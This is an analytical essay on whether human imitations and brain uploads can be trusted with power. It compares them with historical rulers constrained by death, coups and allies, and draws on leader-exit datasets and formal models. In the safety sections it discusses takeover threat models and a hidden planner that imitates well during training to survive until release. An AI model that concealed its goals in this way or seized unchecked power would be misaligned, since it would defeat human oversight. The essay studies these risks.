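# Death, succession and armed rivals as checks on rulers, and their absence for copyable human imitations

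## Why does the history of rulers bear on AI that imitates humans?

A human imitation is an AI system that does what a particular human, or humans in general, would do in its place. Some AI safety researchers prefer this design to an AI that infers what people value and then pursues it as effectively as it can. They argue that we know roughly how humans behave, including humans with a great deal of power, but have no experience with powerful optimizers. However, the powerful humans we know about aged and died, needed successors, and faced armed rivals who could overthrow them. A program that can copy itself and run indefinitely might face none of these limits. If so, the history of kings, presidents and generals is weaker evidence of how the program would behave than it first appears.

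### Two ways to imitate a person

One way to imitate a human is to train a neural network on records of a person's behaviour. Given a situation, the network assigns a probability to each action the person might take, and training adjusts the network so that the action the person really took becomes more probable. The other way is to scan a brain finely enough to capture its wiring, then run a model of its neurons on a computer. This kind of imitation is called an upload, or whole-brain emulation.

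*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and "simulation" for one that merely matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

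Either kind of imitation is a file plus the hardware that runs it, which gives it abilities no ruler has had. Copying the file produces a second imitation with the same memories and dispositions, and the two diverge only after that. If the running imitation fails, someone can start a stored backup, losing whatever happened since the last save. Faster hardware lets an imitation think more per calendar day. Many copies can also run at once, so copies of one person could in principle staff every ministry of a government and hold every command in its army.

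The hardware needed to run many copies of a human imitation depends on how the imitation is made. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, roughly estimates that one human upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could run at up to about five times human speed. With 20,000 of those chips, one could serve 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading language model. Running many copies would therefore be far easier for an imitation built on a language model than for an upload, at least until somebody found a way to compress the upload.

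Neither method yet yields a faithful copy of a person. The broadest test of training on behaviour, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), gave the language model GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to 500 questions and compared these "digital twins" with their humans on 164 further outcomes. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, against 0.629 for random answers, but twins given only demographic facts did about as well. The correlation between twins and humans was about 0.2. Other results are more favourable. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites agents built from interviews that reproduced people's survey answers 86% as often as the people reproduced their own. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat game in which friends of one author picked the real author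 over an imitation in only 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to rule out guessing.

If an imitation might hold power, its accuracy in situations the imitated person has never met matters most. HugAgent, a test that researchers at MIT and elsewhere built from interviews with 54 people, measures this. The best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 77.56% of the time but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations only 68.61% of the time, according to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). The people's own answers were 85.66% consistent after two weeks. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer on the new situations, so the gap may already be smaller.

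In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and searched for food. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the reported 91% accuracy covers only a handful of behaviours and that the model can't learn or remember, because its connections never change. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has fully mapped even a mouse's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Very capable AI could shorten that greatly, though *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the physical work of scanning and testing would still take about a year or more.

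### The case for trusting an imitation

Cohen and Hutter give the most direct defence of imitations in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. "No human has ever gained total control over humanity," they write, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from humans, so a highly advanced imitator should end up far from that outcome. They contrast this with AI agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They consider those agents a real extinction risk.

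Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve a planning process inside the imitator taking control of it. Predicting a person who plans does require something that can plan, and a planner might conclude that seizing control serves its goal. They reply that predicting humans requires human-like planning, which is competent and a bit lazy, and that computing a plan inside a program is different from carrying it out. A subtler objection is that a hidden planner might imitate well during training so that it survives until its release. They answer that the only useful thing such a planner would do during training is approve the output of the part that models the human. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this last argument depends on the design of the network.

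Cole Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, is less confident about that. He suspects that imitation learning with very large networks is unsafe by default, and he proposes training an imitator from scratch on recordings of a person's brain and actions, which he regards as a gradual form of uploading. Early in training the brain recordings would be recent, so the person's actions would be easy to predict. Later the recordings would be increasingly out of date, so the network would have to model the person instead of reading off a decision already made.

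Wyeth adds an argument about loyalty to the case for trust. If someone scanned your brain and ran the copy faster than you, the copy would be more capable than you but, he thinks, would still care about much the same things. His weaker thesis is that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. He expects that even an emulation that had become the single dominant power in the world would guard its original and grant her privileges. His stronger thesis is that near-perfect alignment between original and emulation is possible, and he believes this roughly holds for some people and not for others. He also expects a copy to drift away from its original over time unless someone takes steps to prevent this.

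Even if the technical disputes are resolved favorably and the imitation is faithful, the case still has a gap, because it relies on the observation that nobody has ever gained total control. Perhaps nobody wanted it enough, or perhaps some people did but ran out of time or met a stronger army. Alexander died at 32, and a coalition of states beat Napoleon. If death and rivals were what stopped them, a faithful imitation of an ambitious person might go further than the person could and still be faithful. The claim that few humans would accept extinction survives this objection better, since it concerns what people want, not what they can get. But it leaves room for a great deal of domination short of extinction. Wyeth's weaker thesis has a similar limit, because an emulation that protects its original need not protect anyone else.

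### Who keeps an upload in line?

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley disputes the idea that human values make an upload safe. He uses "upload" broadly, to include a network that has learned to simulate a person from data. He argues that having human desires, as Stalin did, is quite different from being devoted to other people's. Most people do have a conscience and some sense of fairness, but societies still need locks, police and courts to keep people with ordinary abilities behaving decently. Those arrangements stop working on a person who gains superhuman abilities.

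He argues from history that almost no autocrats have been close to aligned with their citizens' well-being, though he concedes that people who become autocrats may be a biased sample. Uploads would also be faster than human autocrats, and could be backed up, duplicated and merged with copies that had diverged only slightly. His remedy is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Without such a system, he thinks uploading is more dangerous than AI.

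A reader raised a similar worry with Wyeth, that big differences in power have always tended to lead to abuse and uploading allows bigger ones than ever. Another asked about uploads who turn out to be ruthless. Wyeth answered that he has more than ten people in mind, and eventually perhaps everyone, and that the others would "band together and enforce norms, exactly like we do now." That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on outside enforcement and not just on the character of the imitation. Dearnaley also ends up relying on outside enforcement, but he and Wyeth disagree about whether other uploads could supply it.

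### Checks and restraint

An external check is anything outside a ruler's own character that can end or limit the ruler's power, either by acting or because the ruler expects it to act. Examples include a palace guard that might mutiny, an election, a neighbouring army and a failing heart. Restraint is a disposition to limit or give up power even when nothing outside compels it. Relinquishment means leaving power, or giving up a large part of it, without being removed. A ruler can relinquish power out of restraint, because of a check, or for both reasons, and these cases look alike to a distant observer.

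Checks on rulers affect the historical record in three ways. First, they remove rulers. A coup or a death ends the reign, and nobody learns what the ruler would have done with another thirty years. Second, they deter rulers. A king who expects his barons to revolt may leave their land alone for his whole life, and a chronicler who sees no revolt may credit the king with moderation. Third, they select who gains power and who keeps it. Voters may reject candidates who look dangerous, and reckless rulers may fall early, so that long reigns belong disproportionately to the cautious. But where people gain power through violent struggle, the winners may be more ruthless than most people, in which case the record makes humans in general look worse than they are. Dearnaley concedes this bias, which matters for imitations because whoever builds one can choose whom to copy.

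We need a counterfactual to separate checks from restraint. A relinquishment is check-dependent if it would not have happened without the external check. Suppose General Marrow retires to her farm after governing an island republic for twelve years. Two garrison commanders had agreed to march on the capital if she stayed, and she suspected as much. Her retirement was check-dependent if she would have stayed on had the commanders been loyal beyond doubt and everything else, including her character, been the same. This is true even though nobody threatened her. The plot alone doesn't make her retirement check-dependent, because she might have retired without it.

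The definition has to say which check is absent. Suppose Marrow was also seriously ill, and either the illness or the plot would have been enough to make her retire. She would then have stayed only if both were removed. An imitation might escape illness and still face armed opponents, so what we learn from her case depends on which checks the imitation does not face.

Let R₁ = 1 if a ruler gives up power with the check in place, and R₀ = 1 if the same ruler would do so without it. Among rulers who give up power with the check in place, the share who do so only because of it is P(R₀ = 0 | R₁ = 1). If 30 of 100 rulers give up power, 20 of them only because of the check, then only 10 would do so without it. Using the 30% rate to forecast what the same rulers would do without the check would therefore overstate the true rate by a factor of three.

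That arithmetic assumes that checks never keep a ruler in office, but they sometimes do. Dearnaley remarks that dictators basically never retire, because a person with that many enemies is no longer safe without power. If five of the 70 rulers who stayed did so only because they feared their rivals, then 15 of the 100 would leave without the check, and the overstatement would fall to a factor of two. If enough rulers stayed out of fear, the overstatement would disappear or become an understatement.

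These numbers are made up, and the real ones are hard to get because we can observe R₁ but never R₀ for the same ruler at the same moment. We have to estimate them by comparing rulers under stronger and weaker checks, modeling what a self-interested ruler would do, and closely studying people who left when they seemingly could have stayed.

### The argument in premises

The worry about copyable imitations can now be put as an argument:

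1. Our evidence about how humans behave with great power comes from rulers under external checks.
2. Those checks produced much of the rulers' good conduct and many of their relinquishments.
3. A copyable imitation would lack those checks.
4. So the historical record overstates how far we can trust such an imitation with power.

Our evidence about rulers comes from people who were under checks. For death, this claim is about as certain as a historical claim can be, because no ruler has ever been immortal. For rivals and allies, it holds to varying degrees. A substantial group of rulers whom nobody could realistically have removed, and who knew it, would refute that part of the premise. Even a few such rulers would be informative, because their conduct is the closest we have to a direct observation of R₀.

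The claim that checks produced much of rulers' good conduct is the easiest to test against evidence. It would be false if rulers gave up power about as often, and governed about as well, where checks were weak as where they were strong. Individual rulers who gave up power or governed well also count against it, provided they were secure, healthy and under no pressing need to settle the succession. A ruler who retired at 80 while the army was restless is therefore little evidence against it.

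Whether an imitation would lack these checks depends on how people build and run it. A single upload that needs 20,000 chips also needs a data centre, electricity and people to maintain them, and any of those people might be able to switch it off. If many people have imitations, the imitations may restrain one another, as Wyeth expects. The premise that imitations lack checks fails if the surviving checks, or new ones that people build, are about as strong as the old ones. The premise looks much more plausible for an imitation that already controls its own hardware and the guards who protect it.

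The conclusion could be false even if all three premises were true. A person who has lived under checks for decades may have formed habits that no longer depend on them, and a faithful imitation might inherit those habits. Checks may also have made some rulers worse by frightening them, and this harm may have outweighed the improvement in others. If struggles for power have mostly favoured ruthless people, an unchecked imitation of someone gentler might deserve more trust than the record of rulers suggests.

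The conclusion also doesn't mean that an AI that optimizes inferred values would be safer. When the reader raised the danger of uploading ruthless people, Wyeth replied that it seemed a much smaller risk than the one we already face from unaligned AI. Someone could accept all four steps and still agree with him about that.

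## How do rulers leave office?

Counting how rulers have left office is the simplest first test of whether checks caused most relinquishments of power. Political scientists have sorted thousands of departures by type. Their counts are good evidence of how often force removed a ruler, but much weaker evidence of how often a ruler left freely, because the categories mostly describe whether anyone broke the rules.

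### What Archigos records

The standard source is the Archigos dataset, which covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, *Introducing Archigos*). A later version runs to the end of 2015 (*Archigos* project home page). Archigos records whoever actually held power, with or without the formal title. For example, it counts Rafael Trujillo as still in power between 1938 and 1942, when he ran the Dominican Republic without formally being president. Without this rule, a ruler who only changed titles would appear to have given up power.

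An exit is regular if it follows the country's rules and customs, as with retirement, a term limit or defeat in an election. An exit is irregular if someone removes the leader against those rules, usually by force or the threat of it, as in a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Foreign removal means direct intervention by another state, such as an invasion. A coup by domestic soldiers with foreign help still counts as irregular, so Archigos classifies the overthrows of Allende in Chile and Mossadeq in Iran that way. Natural deaths, suicides and retirements because of ill health have separate codes.

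The 2004 version has 3,025 entries, including 169 leaders who were still in office and three whose exit is unknown. Of the rest, 1,955 (69%) left in a regular way and 577 (20%) in an irregular one. Another 184 (6%) died naturally, 60 (2%) retired because of ill health, 72 (3%) lost power to another state and five killed themselves.

The regular category is too broad for the 69% to show widespread restraint. It includes a prime minister who lost an election, a president who had to leave at the end of a second term, and a dictator who could have stayed but chose to leave. Only the dictator is a plausible case of restraint, and Archigos codes his exit the same way as the others. The dataset also mixes democracies with autocracies, and most of its leaders had little time to become entrenched, with half holding power for two years or less.

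Goemans and his colleagues classified irregular exits after 1918 by who removed the ruler. They counted 501 forced removals, including foreign interventions. Soldiers, other members of the government or rivals within a military regime were responsible for 334 of these, or two-thirds. Rebel forces were responsible for 54 and popular protest for 31.

### How autocrats fall

Milan Svolik found much the same pattern among authoritarian leaders alone. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counts 316 who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. The manner of exit was clear for 303 of them:

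- Regime insiders removed 205 (68%).
- Popular uprisings removed 32 (11%).
- Public pressure to democratize led 30 (10%) to step down.
- Assassins killed 20 (7%).
- Foreign intervention removed 16 (5%).

Svolik calls any removal of a ruler by insiders a coup d'état, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. Autocrats have been in more danger from the people they worked with than from protesters.

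Svolik's 68% excludes natural deaths and every exit that followed a constitutional process, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. In *svolik_leader*, the documentation of his full dataset, 202 of the 643 exits with a recorded type were coups (about 31%) and 86 were due to sickness or death (about 13%). *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) cites a similar estimate by Frantz and Stein that coups make up nearly a third of exits in autocracies and regular transitions just over a fifth.

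Svolik's dataset also has a code for resignation, which it defines as leaving voluntarily, typically to retire. This is the closest any of these datasets comes to counting rulers who gave up power. The documentation gives totals only for the three most common types of exit. The third is the departure of interim leaders, with 59 cases, so there can be at most 59 resignations, or about 9% of exits. The resignation code might miss some leaders who gave up power by declining to run again or obeying a term limit, and it might include some who resigned under pressure.

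These shares have changed over time. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10% in the decade to 2012, according to *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz). The share who fell amid revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. The shares also depend on how long a ruler has lasted. Among autocrats after the Cold War who had ruled for 20 years or more, excluding monarchs, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%, followed by revolts at 24%, while coups accounted for only 10% (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022, *After Putin*). By the time a ruler has lasted two decades, his allies are usually no longer able to carry out a coup.

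### Exits by size of coalition

*Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) sorts exits by the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition may be a handful of generals and relatives in a dictatorship, but in a democracy it is a large part of the electorate. The paper scores coalition size from 0 to 1 in five steps and applies the scores to Archigos data, which it extends to the end of 2016. The table gives the percentage of leaders at each step who left in each way.

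| How the leader left | Smallest coalition (0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Largest coalition (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 23.9 | 57.1 | 60.6 | 86.0 | 94.7 |
| Irregular | 46.5 | 26.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Died in office | 12.9 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Foreign removal | 8.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The columns add up to between 91% and 98%, and most of the missing leaders were probably still in office.

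Leaders with the smallest coalitions also last longer, 5.24 years on average against 3.09 for those with the largest, so the two groups' shares of exits are not directly comparable. Dividing each share by the average time in office gives a rough hazard, the yearly chance that a ruler still in office leaves in that way. The hazard of irregular removal is about 8.9% a year with the smallest coalitions and 0.2% with the largest. For regular exit the figures are about 4.6% and 31%, and for death about 2.5% and 0.9%. Better medicine probably explains part of the difference in deaths, since large coalitions are much more common in recent decades.

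Regular exit is thus nearly seven times as frequent per year where a ruler needs the support of many people. Most of this gap presumably comes from elections and term limits, since democratic politicians are unlikely to be seven times as restrained as autocrats. The selection of candidates may also explain some of it.

A ruler with a tiny coalition who faces a 9% chance each year of violent or illegal removal is under a severe check, though a different one from elections. The table therefore doesn't compare checked rulers with unchecked ones. The first column may include a few rulers whom nobody could have removed, but the coalition score doesn't identify them.

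### What the labels hide

A regular exit can be forced. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) recounts how Jacob Zuma resigned as president of South Africa in 2018 because his own party made him. Nobody broke a rule, so this would be a regular exit under the Archigos definitions.

Coding pressure directly is also difficult. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019), which covers 126 authoritarian rulers since 1950 in countries of at least 10 million people, records whether each ruler was pushed out. It lists Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria as having resigned, but also as having been forced to retire by the army and the public. For Reynaldo Bignone, Argentina's last military ruler, it lists the type of exit as "voluntary retirement" and the entry under "pushed out?" as "Yes/No". The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) has a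 separate code for coerced resignations, which it ties to poor performance, public discontent and demonstrations. This code helps where the pressure was visible in the streets, but it would miss a quiet warning from a general.

Rulers have good reason to act on such a warning. In Archigos, 93% of leaders who left in a regular way suffered no exile, prison or death in the following year. Only 19% of those removed irregularly avoided all three, while 43% went into exile, 18% went to prison and 20% were killed. Countries with frequent coups may treat all former rulers more harshly, so the manner of exit may not explain the whole gap. Still, a ruler who sees a coup coming can often expect to do better by resigning first. If she resigns in time, the dataset records a regular exit instead of a coup, even though the threat of a coup made her resign.

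A ruler's death in office can resemble a forced removal. The Brazilian army deposed Getúlio Vargas in 1945, and he returned as an elected president, then killed himself in 1954 to avoid being forced out again, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. Goemans and his colleagues describe suicide as a form of natural death, although their table lists it separately. Merging the two would group Vargas with rulers whose health failed.

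It is also a mistake to assume that a ruler who resigns has given up power. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 after 29 years but kept power as chairman of the Security Council until his successor forced him out of that post during the protests of January 2022. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz therefore count him as the country's leader until 2022. A dataset of formal titles would have recorded a voluntary retirement in 2019.

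Term limits are the most interesting part of regular exits because a leader who reaches one can either leave or try to change the rules. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Kristin McKie's finding that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed. That roughly two-thirds did not try may be the best evidence for restraint in any of these counts, but it is limited because leaders who expected to fail had little reason to try.

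Newer data support this. Corrales and Stokes studied 27 cases since 1999 in which elected leaders eroded democracy. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six of those 20 lost an election, and six left because of term limits. Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico was among those who obeyed a term limit, partly, Corrales and Stokes say, because he had a handpicked successor from his own party. Rafael Correa of Ecuador stepped aside after leaders of his party, fearing he would lose, encouraged him to.

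Rulers can remove these checks. Zhu counts 83 attempts by leaders between 1945 and 2023 to extend their terms unconstitutionally, of which 64 succeeded. Freedom House's *Presidential Term-Limit Evasion Is a Global Problem* (2026) reports that El Salvador's legislature, which President Bukele's loyalists dominate, abolished term limits in July 2025, and that Chad's government did the same in October. *Patterns of Executive Removal and Its Consequences in Democratic Backsliding Countries* (Watanabe, Inata and Kellam, 2026) finds that in Asia and Latin America, how leaders leave office is related to how far democracy has eroded. One likely reason is that opponents have fewer regular ways to remove leaders who have dismantled more of the rules.

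### What a death conceals

Counts of exits also miss coups that would have happened if the ruler had not left office first, and better labels would not solve this. General Marrow, the imaginary island ruler, retired after twelve years while two garrison commanders stood ready to march. Suppose that she had instead died of a stroke in her tenth year, and that the commanders would have deposed her in her twelfth. Let T_death = 10 and T_coup = 12 be the years in which each cause would have ended her rule if it had been the only one. Her rule ends at the smaller of the two, so the dataset records a death in office and no coup.

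Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, in which several causes could end something and we observe only the one that happens first. The share of rulers who died in office is therefore not the share who would have ruled forever if they had been immortal. A copy of Marrow that could not have a stroke, but faced the same commanders, would have ruled for two more years.

The problem is worse when death comes before a coup, because no later record can show when the coup would have happened. If a ruler survives a coup, we can usually still learn when she died. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recorded the cause of death of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office, and Smith's *National Political Leaders and Causes of Death* has since extended the list of leaders to January 2022. But to predict how long an imitation that does not age would last in office, we would want to know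 about the coups that death prevented.

For rulers with the smallest coalitions, the rough risks of the four kinds of exit add up to about 17% a year, which would mean an average reign of 5.7 years if the risks were constant. Natural death ended about one in eight of these reigns. Without it, the total risk would fall to about 15% a year, and the average reign would lengthen by only about a year, to 6.7 years.

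That calculation understates the importance of death for entrenched rulers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that a small-coalition ruler's risk of removal falls the longer she stays, so after 20 years in power, death may be the main remaining threat to her rule. The calculation also assumes that the other risks would stay the same without death, but they might change, because supporters tend to desert a ruler they know is dying. We cannot tell from data on first exits alone whether the risks are independent.

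If we also take away irregular and foreign removal, only regular exits remain. At 4.6% a year, they would give an average reign of about 22 years. This figure counts every regular exit as voluntary, but some of these rulers lost votes, reached term limits or resigned to avoid a coup. Without those pressures the average would be longer, unless enough other rulers stayed only because they were afraid to leave.

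## How far do armed rivals and allies restrain a ruler?

One person can't patrol a capital, collect a country's taxes and guard herself while she sleeps, so every ruler depends on soldiers, officials and allies who can refuse orders. Counts of coups miss any ruler who held back for fear of such people, so we also need models of how they choose and cases in which a ruler's allies grew stronger or weaker while the ruler stayed the same.

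Romania in December 1989 shows how quickly obedience can end. After years of shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara, and Nicolae Ceauşescu's government called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force against the population. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were executed after a summary military trial, as Svolik recounts. He fell because the army stopped obeying him, though his character and formal powers were the same as they had been a month earlier.

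### From first among equals to established autocrat

Allies support a ruler because they expect rewards such as money, posts or policies they like. Myerson (2008) points out that anyone competing for power needs a reputation for reliably rewarding supporters. But once a ruler has beaten his rivals, he may no longer need such broad support and may be tempted to ignore the people who gave it. A dictatorship has no court independent enough to hold him to his promises, so his allies' main remedy is to threaten to replace him.

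*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models how well the threat of rebellion restrains a ruler, and Svolik's later book develops the argument. A ruler starts out as first among equals, with allies strong enough to remove him. He can sometimes take some of their power, perhaps by giving a vacant command to a relative. Because dictatorships are secretive, the allies see only signs of what he has done, and they may mistake an innocent act for a power grab or miss a real one. A rebellion may fail, and failed rebels can expect prison or death, so the allies let some suspicious signs pass. Each successful grab strengthens the ruler and makes the next rebellion less likely to win, so the next grab is safer.

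Svolik calls an autocrat "contested" while his allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, and "established" once they no longer can. He expects few rulers to become established, because a ruler has to succeed at several power grabs in a row. If each had a 70% chance of success and a ruler needed four, only about 24% of those who tried would become established. Established rulers tend to last, like Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century. Machiavelli made a similar distinction between the king of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, and the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his slaves.

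Boix and Svolik give an exact condition for rebellion in a closely related model in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. Suppose that governing General Marrow's island republic takes 60% of the power there, counting troops, money and followers. Marrow has 10% herself, her allies have 50%, and people outside her government have the other 40%. A challenger who unites all the outsiders still needs 20 points from Marrow's allies, so 40% of them have to defect. If Marrow then takes 10 points from her allies, they have only 40 left, and half of them would have to defect to give the challenger the same 20 points.

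An ally who stays loyal receives b if Marrow survives and nothing if she falls. An ally who joins the challenger receives θ, the reward he offers, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. Each ally hears about θ privately and slightly inaccurately, so nobody can be sure what the others will do. In equilibrium, an ally who is exactly undecided thinks that any proportion of the allies, from none to all, is equally likely to rebel. If 40% must defect for the rebellion to succeed, she therefore puts the chance of failure at 40%. Loyalty is worth 0.4b to her and rebellion is worth θ − 0.4r, and the two are equal when θ = 0.4(b + r). More generally, an ally rebels when her estimate of θ is greater than

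ρ\*(b + r), where ρ\* = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ).

λ is the ruler's own share of power, κ is the share needed to govern, and ρ\* is the proportion of allies who must defect. The table sets b = 1 for an ally whom Marrow pays, b = 0 for an ally whom she cheats, and r = 2.

| Marrow's share of power | Allies' share | Allies who must defect | Offer that wins over a paid ally | Offer that wins over a cheated ally |
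|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 67% | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 20% | 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose the best challenger can offer 1.1. While Marrow has 10% or 20% of the power, that offer is too low to tempt allies she pays but high enough to win over allies she cheats, so she has good reason to pay them. At 30%, even allies who receive nothing stay loyal. After two successful power grabs, she no longer needs to keep her promises, though her character hasn't changed. Beyond 40%, everyone else on the island together has less than the 60% needed to govern, so no rebellion can replace her.

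Timoneda disputes the idea that rulers escape their allies' control through subtle, gradual power grabs. Many of the steps towards personal rule, such as appointing loyalists or creating paramilitary units, are easy for allies to notice. This is a fair criticism of the emphasis on secrecy, but allies may fail to stop even a power grab they can all see. Only those who rebel take the risk, while every ally benefits if the ruler backs down, so each would prefer somebody else to go first.

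### Why allies fail to unite

Allies also have reason to fear one another. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group can eliminate a weaker group, but nobody can credibly promise to spare his partners afterwards. If three men have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker man foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three survive.

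If a man with a power of 10 joins them, the original three, who have 12 between them, can safely eliminate him. Acemoglu and his colleagues compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death. But if Stalin is there too, with a power of 20, no one is eliminated. The other four outweigh him by 22 to 20, but Beria won't help them because he can see that he would be next, and the other three have only 12. Stalin can't find a partner for a purge either, because whoever helped him would also be next.

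Stalin repeatedly found allies against his rivals. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes how he first joined Kamenev and Zinoviev to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin, then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to expel Kamenev and Zinoviev. Trotsky stayed out of that second fight and was the next to lose his position. Stalin then turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and by 1930 he was the clear leader of the Soviet Union. Over the next decade, all six men either died on his orders or killed themselves just before they would have.

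Polborn and Polborn explain such alliances with a model in which the outcome of a fight is uncertain. An attacker with power a beats a defender with power d with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α), so a higher α gives the stronger side a bigger advantage. Two men with 60% and 40% of the power split the benefits of ruling in those proportions in peacetime. If α = 2, the stronger man would win a fight 69% of the time, so he does better by attacking. If α = 0.5, the weaker man would win 45% of the time, so he attacks. Rule by two people is stable only if α is exactly 1. Rule by three can be stable, but only if they differ substantially in power and fights are neither too predictable nor too random. People may join an attack even though they expect to fight their partners later, because they have some chance of winning that fight too.

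Armed rivals restrain one another for as long as their group lasts, but their struggle can leave one person with no rivals.

### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, explains why allies may stay with a ruler who gives them little. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who could join a ruler's base of support. The winning coalition, of size W, comes from this group. The ratio W/S is about a half in a democracy and close to zero in a personal autocracy.

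Gehlbach and his colleagues work through a simplified version. Suppose the government has revenue of $1 billion, the selectorate has 1,000 members and the ruler needs the support of only ten. A challenger could promise ten supporters $100 million each. After taking power, he might prefer others in the selectorate, so a defector has only a 10 in 1,000 chance of keeping a place. The promise is therefore worth $1 million to each supporter. The ruler can match it by paying his ten supporters $1 million each, which leaves him $990 million. If he needed 500 supporters, he would still pay each $1 million but would keep only half the revenue. In general, with revenue R, a selectorate of S members and W supporters needed, the ruler pays each supporter R/S and keeps R(1 − W/S).

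The full theory lets rulers spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, as well as on private rewards for supporters. Suppose $500 million would build roads worth $2 million to each member of the selectorate. If the ruler shared that money among ten supporters, each would get $50 million, so they would prefer the cash. Among 500 supporters, each would get only $1 million, so they would prefer the roads. The same ruler might therefore look public-spirited with 500 supporters and corrupt with ten. Checks can produce good conduct in this way without anyone threatening a coup.

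Loyalty is strongest when W/S, the winning coalition's share of the selectorate, is small, because a defector has a lot to lose and little chance of a place under the next ruler. The figures that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith collected only partly fit this, because leaders with the smallest coalitions lasted longer but also faced far more irregular removals. Coalition size alone may be a poor guide, since a junta of ten drawn from twenty officers has a small W but a large W/S. Anything that let a ruler manage with fewer supporters, including automated armies, would reduce the total spent on keeping them loyal.

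### Can a council bind a ruler?

Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. Boix and Svolik argue that such bodies bind a ruler only while his allies could credibly threaten to rebel. Without a council that lets them see what the ruler is doing, the allies can't tell whether he has cheated them or revenue has fallen. To deter cheating, they have to threaten rebellion whenever he fails to pay, so they may overthrow an honest ruler in a bad year. If a council can check the accounts, the allies need to rebel only when he cheats or shuts the council out.

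Suppose, in Boix and Svolik's model, that the allies' promised share is half of revenue in a good year, four years in five are good, and a rebellion by unpaid allies succeeds half the time. Without a council, a ruler keeps his promise only if he values next year at 77% or more of this year. With a council, the threshold is 71%. If rebellions succeed only one time in ten, the thresholds rise to 94% without a council and 93% with one. If rebellions can't succeed, no ruler who values next year even slightly less than this one keeps the promise, with or without a council. The model also implies that a more patient ruler is easier to hold to a bargain, so a longer life could make him more cooperative as long as rebellion remained possible.

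Gehlbach and his colleagues reach a similar result with a model based on Myerson's work, in which a ruler needs supporters to fight off challengers. A weak ruler pays both supporters even without a council, because he needs them both. A very strong ruler gets their help however he treats them. A council makes the difference only for rulers in between.

The Soviet Politburo is unusually good evidence because its formal rules stayed much the same while the balance of power changed. Before the Purges of 1936–38, its members decided important matters together and generally followed the rules. Afterwards, Stalin chose who took part, set the agenda and called informal meetings, often late at night and with no record of decisions. His associates regained some independence during the Second World War because the war effort required it. As soon as the war ended, he attacked them to restore his dominance.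 When his health declined and he was often away from Moscow, the others began holding regular meetings without him, with clear rules and committees. They held 39 of these meetings in 1950. Collective leadership returned after his death.

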